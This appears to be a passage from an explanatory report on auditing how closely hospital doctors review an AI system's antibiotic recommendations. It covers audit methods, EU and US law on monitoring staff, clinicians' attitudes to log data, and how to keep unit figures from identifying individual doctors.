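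Many American radiology practices have moved to peer learning, in which a radiologist voluntarily submits a case and a leader presents it to the group without naming anyone. RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe* contrasts this with the "blame and shame" often associated with traditional peer review. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* (2018) likewise allows discovered errors to be used only for education, not punishment. Teaching is probably the best use for the wrong antibiotics that the audit finds, but voluntary submissions can't replace the random sample, because radiologists are unlikely to submit an error they never noticed. ACR's *RADPEER QI* programme now combines the two approaches.

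### Comparing the methods

The table also includes eye tracking for comparison, although the audit would not use it. The four meanings of "review" are those from the first section: opportunity, act, quality and record.

| Method | What it reaches | Burden | Intrusiveness | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-judged charts | Quality, in real care | High: about 50 hours a quarter at 10 minutes a chart | Low, if reviewers don't know the doctor | Reviewers go easy on colleagues |
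| Unit statistics | Opportunity, and weak evidence of the act | Low once someone has built the report | Low, if the unit is large enough | Staff open explanations without reading them |
| Seeded cases | Quality, and the act by inference | About 20 minutes per doctor at a minute a case, plus preparation | Moderate | Doctors take extra care or share answers |
| Reasons on random acceptances | Record, and some evidence of the act | About an hour a quarter for the unit, plus checking | Moderate | Stock phrases, or text from a chatbot |
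| Eye tracking | Act | High | High | Looking without reading |

The chart sample is the most burdensome method, but it best measures what happens to patients. A hospital that can use only one method should probably choose the chart sample, even if it has to make the sample smaller.

### Amazon's scanners and European law

In the EU, the audit must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation even if the hospital publishes only averages, because calculating them requires processing individual doctors' data. The hospital needs a legal basis for this processing and may collect only the data needed for the audit's purpose. It should not rely on the doctors' consent as that basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

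The French data protection authority, the CNIL, applied these rules to Amazon's warehouses in December 2023 and fined the company €32 million. Workers used handheld scanners that recorded every item. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that the regulator found unlawful. One flagged a worker who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the last one, and two measured interruptions in scanning. The CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators on each worker for 31 days. It thought real-time data and weekly statistics would be enough for managers to help, assess and train workers.

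Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, overturned the part of the CNIL's decision about the indicators. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the French court held that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe the workers' rights. It agreed with the CNIL that keeping all of them for 31 days, for various purposes, was unlawful, and reduced the fine to €15 million.

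According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court accepted the 1.25-second indicator because it flagged possible storage errors without requiring anyone to work at a particular speed, and the idle-time indicator because it recorded only gaps of more than ten minutes. A hospital could argue by analogy that it may flag antibiotic orders signed within a second of the recommendation.

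European law doesn't necessarily forbid timing individual doctors, at least in France, though a doctor's work differs from a warehouse worker's and another country's court might weigh the interests differently. The better reasons to avoid it are that it proves little about review and may lose the doctors' trust.

The part of the decision that still stands is a clearer guide. A hospital should decide how long it needs each kind of data and delete what it no longer needs. It could erase each doctor's answers once it has calculated the unit's quarterly results, and keep those results for years. The AI Act's separate duty to keep an AI system's own logs for at least six months does not justify keeping scores about staff for that long.

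In Germany, the hospital might also need its works council's agreement. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The training software and the prompts would almost certainly qualify.

If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Pooling the results might not avoid the requirement, since the courts have applied it to figures for small groups when pressure on the group reaches its members. Public and church hospitals have separate rules on staff representation. The requirement may delay an audit, but a written agreement that bars managers from using the results for discipline would also make the promise not to do so credible.

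Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk AI system at work. This duty covers the antibiotic software, not an audit in which people read charts, and it will not apply to most medical devices until August 2028. A hospital that used AI to evaluate doctors from their logs would be using a second high-risk system, because the Act lists software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. In any case, data protection law requires the hospital to tell staff what it collects. The CNIL faulted Amazon for failing to inform temporary workers properly, and a hospital could easily make the same mistake with locum doctors.

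### Protecting the results in American lawsuits

US hospitals face fewer general limits on monitoring staff, but they have more reason to worry that a patient's lawyer will obtain the results. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 partly protects those results. Safety analyses that a hospital prepares for and reports to a federally listed patient safety organisation are generally confidential and protected from court-ordered disclosure. States also protect peer review, but their rules vary. ACR cites a Virginia statute under which RADPEER reports are privileged and confidential, but a federal court hearing a claim under federal law may not recognise a state's privilege.

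Neither kind of protection covers the original medical record. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (2025) notes that audit trails can serve as evidence in malpractice cases. A hospital could therefore keep its estimate of *r* confidential, but probably not the log that shows when a particular doctor signed an order. The hospital shouldn't tell doctors that everything related to the audit is confidential.

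The confidentiality also means that a regulator or a future patient may never learn that a unit rejects only a third of wrong recommendations. The hospital could reduce this problem by deciding in advance to publish the unit's figures and protecting only the case discussions.

### How clinicians react to log data

*Measuring Time Clinicians Spend Using EHRs in the Inpatient Setting* describes a 2018 survey in which 53% of responding American hospitals used logs from their record systems to track how long clinicians spent on documentation. The study was about reducing the burden of record-keeping. Most doctors would welcome that purpose, but they would be less happy for logs to be used to check whether they read what they sign.

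For *Big brother or big opportunity?* (2025), Burden, Keniston and colleagues held focus groups with 16 leaders of hospital doctors' groups, each from a different organisation. The leaders saw many possible uses for audit-log data, but they distrusted its accuracy and worried about misuse. Their organisations lacked established procedures for acting on the findings. Doctors who expect to be the subject of the data might be warier than these managers.

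In Sweden, patients could see a list of everyone who had opened their records. *The Record is Our Work Tool!* (2016) reports interviews with physicians, many of whom took the list as a sign of distrust. One emergency doctor asked whether patients were supposed to act as the police. The interviews concern monitoring by patients rather than employers, and they don't show that anyone practised differently. But they suggest that doctors may resent even a passive log if they think it was introduced to catch them.

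### Keeping unit figures from identifying people

Group results can reveal an individual's score. Suppose a unit reports that its ten doctors rejected 33 of 50 seeded errors, then reports that its nine full-time doctors rejected 32 of 45. Anyone can subtract and learn that the only part-time doctor rejected one of five. The hospital should therefore fix the groups in advance and never publish results for overlapping ones. It should also withhold a result of 0% or 100%, which reveals everyone's score however large the group is.

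A minimum group size protects privacy and makes the results more precise. With ten doctors and 50 seeded errors, a result of 66% has a 95% interval of about 52 to 78%, so smaller units would learn little from their results. Ten doctors is a reasonable minimum for this design, though no law sets that number. A small rural hospital might have to combine results from several quarters or pool them with those of other hospitals.

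To separate the audit from discipline, the hospital can copy RADPEER, in which each group assigns numbers to its physicians and ACR never learns which number belongs to whom. In the illustrative audit, the analysts would see only the numbers. Someone outside the physicians' line of management would keep the list matching numbers to names, under written rules about when to use it. This separation can fail if the head of the unit also sits on the audit team, or if a chart describes a patient so unusual that everyone knows who treated him.

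### One dangerous doctor among forty

A unit's average can hide a dangerous reviewer. Suppose that 39 doctors each have a two-thirds chance of rejecting any seeded error, and the fortieth never rejects one. On average, the unit would reject 130 of 200 seeded errors, as in the earlier example. In real work, the fortieth doctor handles about 250 recommendations a quarter and accepts all 12 or 13 that are wrong, while a typical colleague would accept about four. Her patients would receive roughly eight more wrong antibiotics every quarter than a typical colleague's, but the hospital's report would look normal.

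The hospital could publish how many doctors had each score, without names. If ten doctors rejected none of the errors they were shown and the other 30 rejected 87%, the average would still be 65%, but the ten zeros would show that 25% of the unit wasn't reviewing. A single zero would not show that a doctor wasn't reviewing, because even if all 40 had a 65% chance of rejecting each error, at least one would score zero by chance in about 19% of quarters.

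Defenders of the design can reply that the hospital should identify a doctor only for cause. After a patient's injury, a pharmacist's complaint or a gross error in the chart sample, the key-holder could give the doctor's name to a peer-review committee, which would then examine many more of her charts. This protects most doctors' privacy and directs the hospital's effort to cases where it has a specific reason for concern.

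The reply is only partly convincing, because somebody has to notice a problem first. As the sepsis example showed, an injury that follows unread software output may never be connected with it. The chart sample would include only seven or eight of this doctor's recommendations a quarter, and on average about one of those would be wrong. Her seeded cases wouldn't reveal the problem either if she took the replay exercise seriously but ignored the software's explanations on the ward.

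But attaching names to the scores wouldn't solve this. If the hospital investigated everyone who rejected two or fewer of five seeded errors, it would investigate her but also about eight of her 39 colleagues who had scored that low by bad luck. To identify her reliably, it would need far more cases from each doctor, as airports collect from their screeners. If each doctor reviewed 214 seeded errors a quarter, mixed with sound recommendations in the same proportion as before, the reviews would take each of them about 14 hours a quarter at a minute a case.
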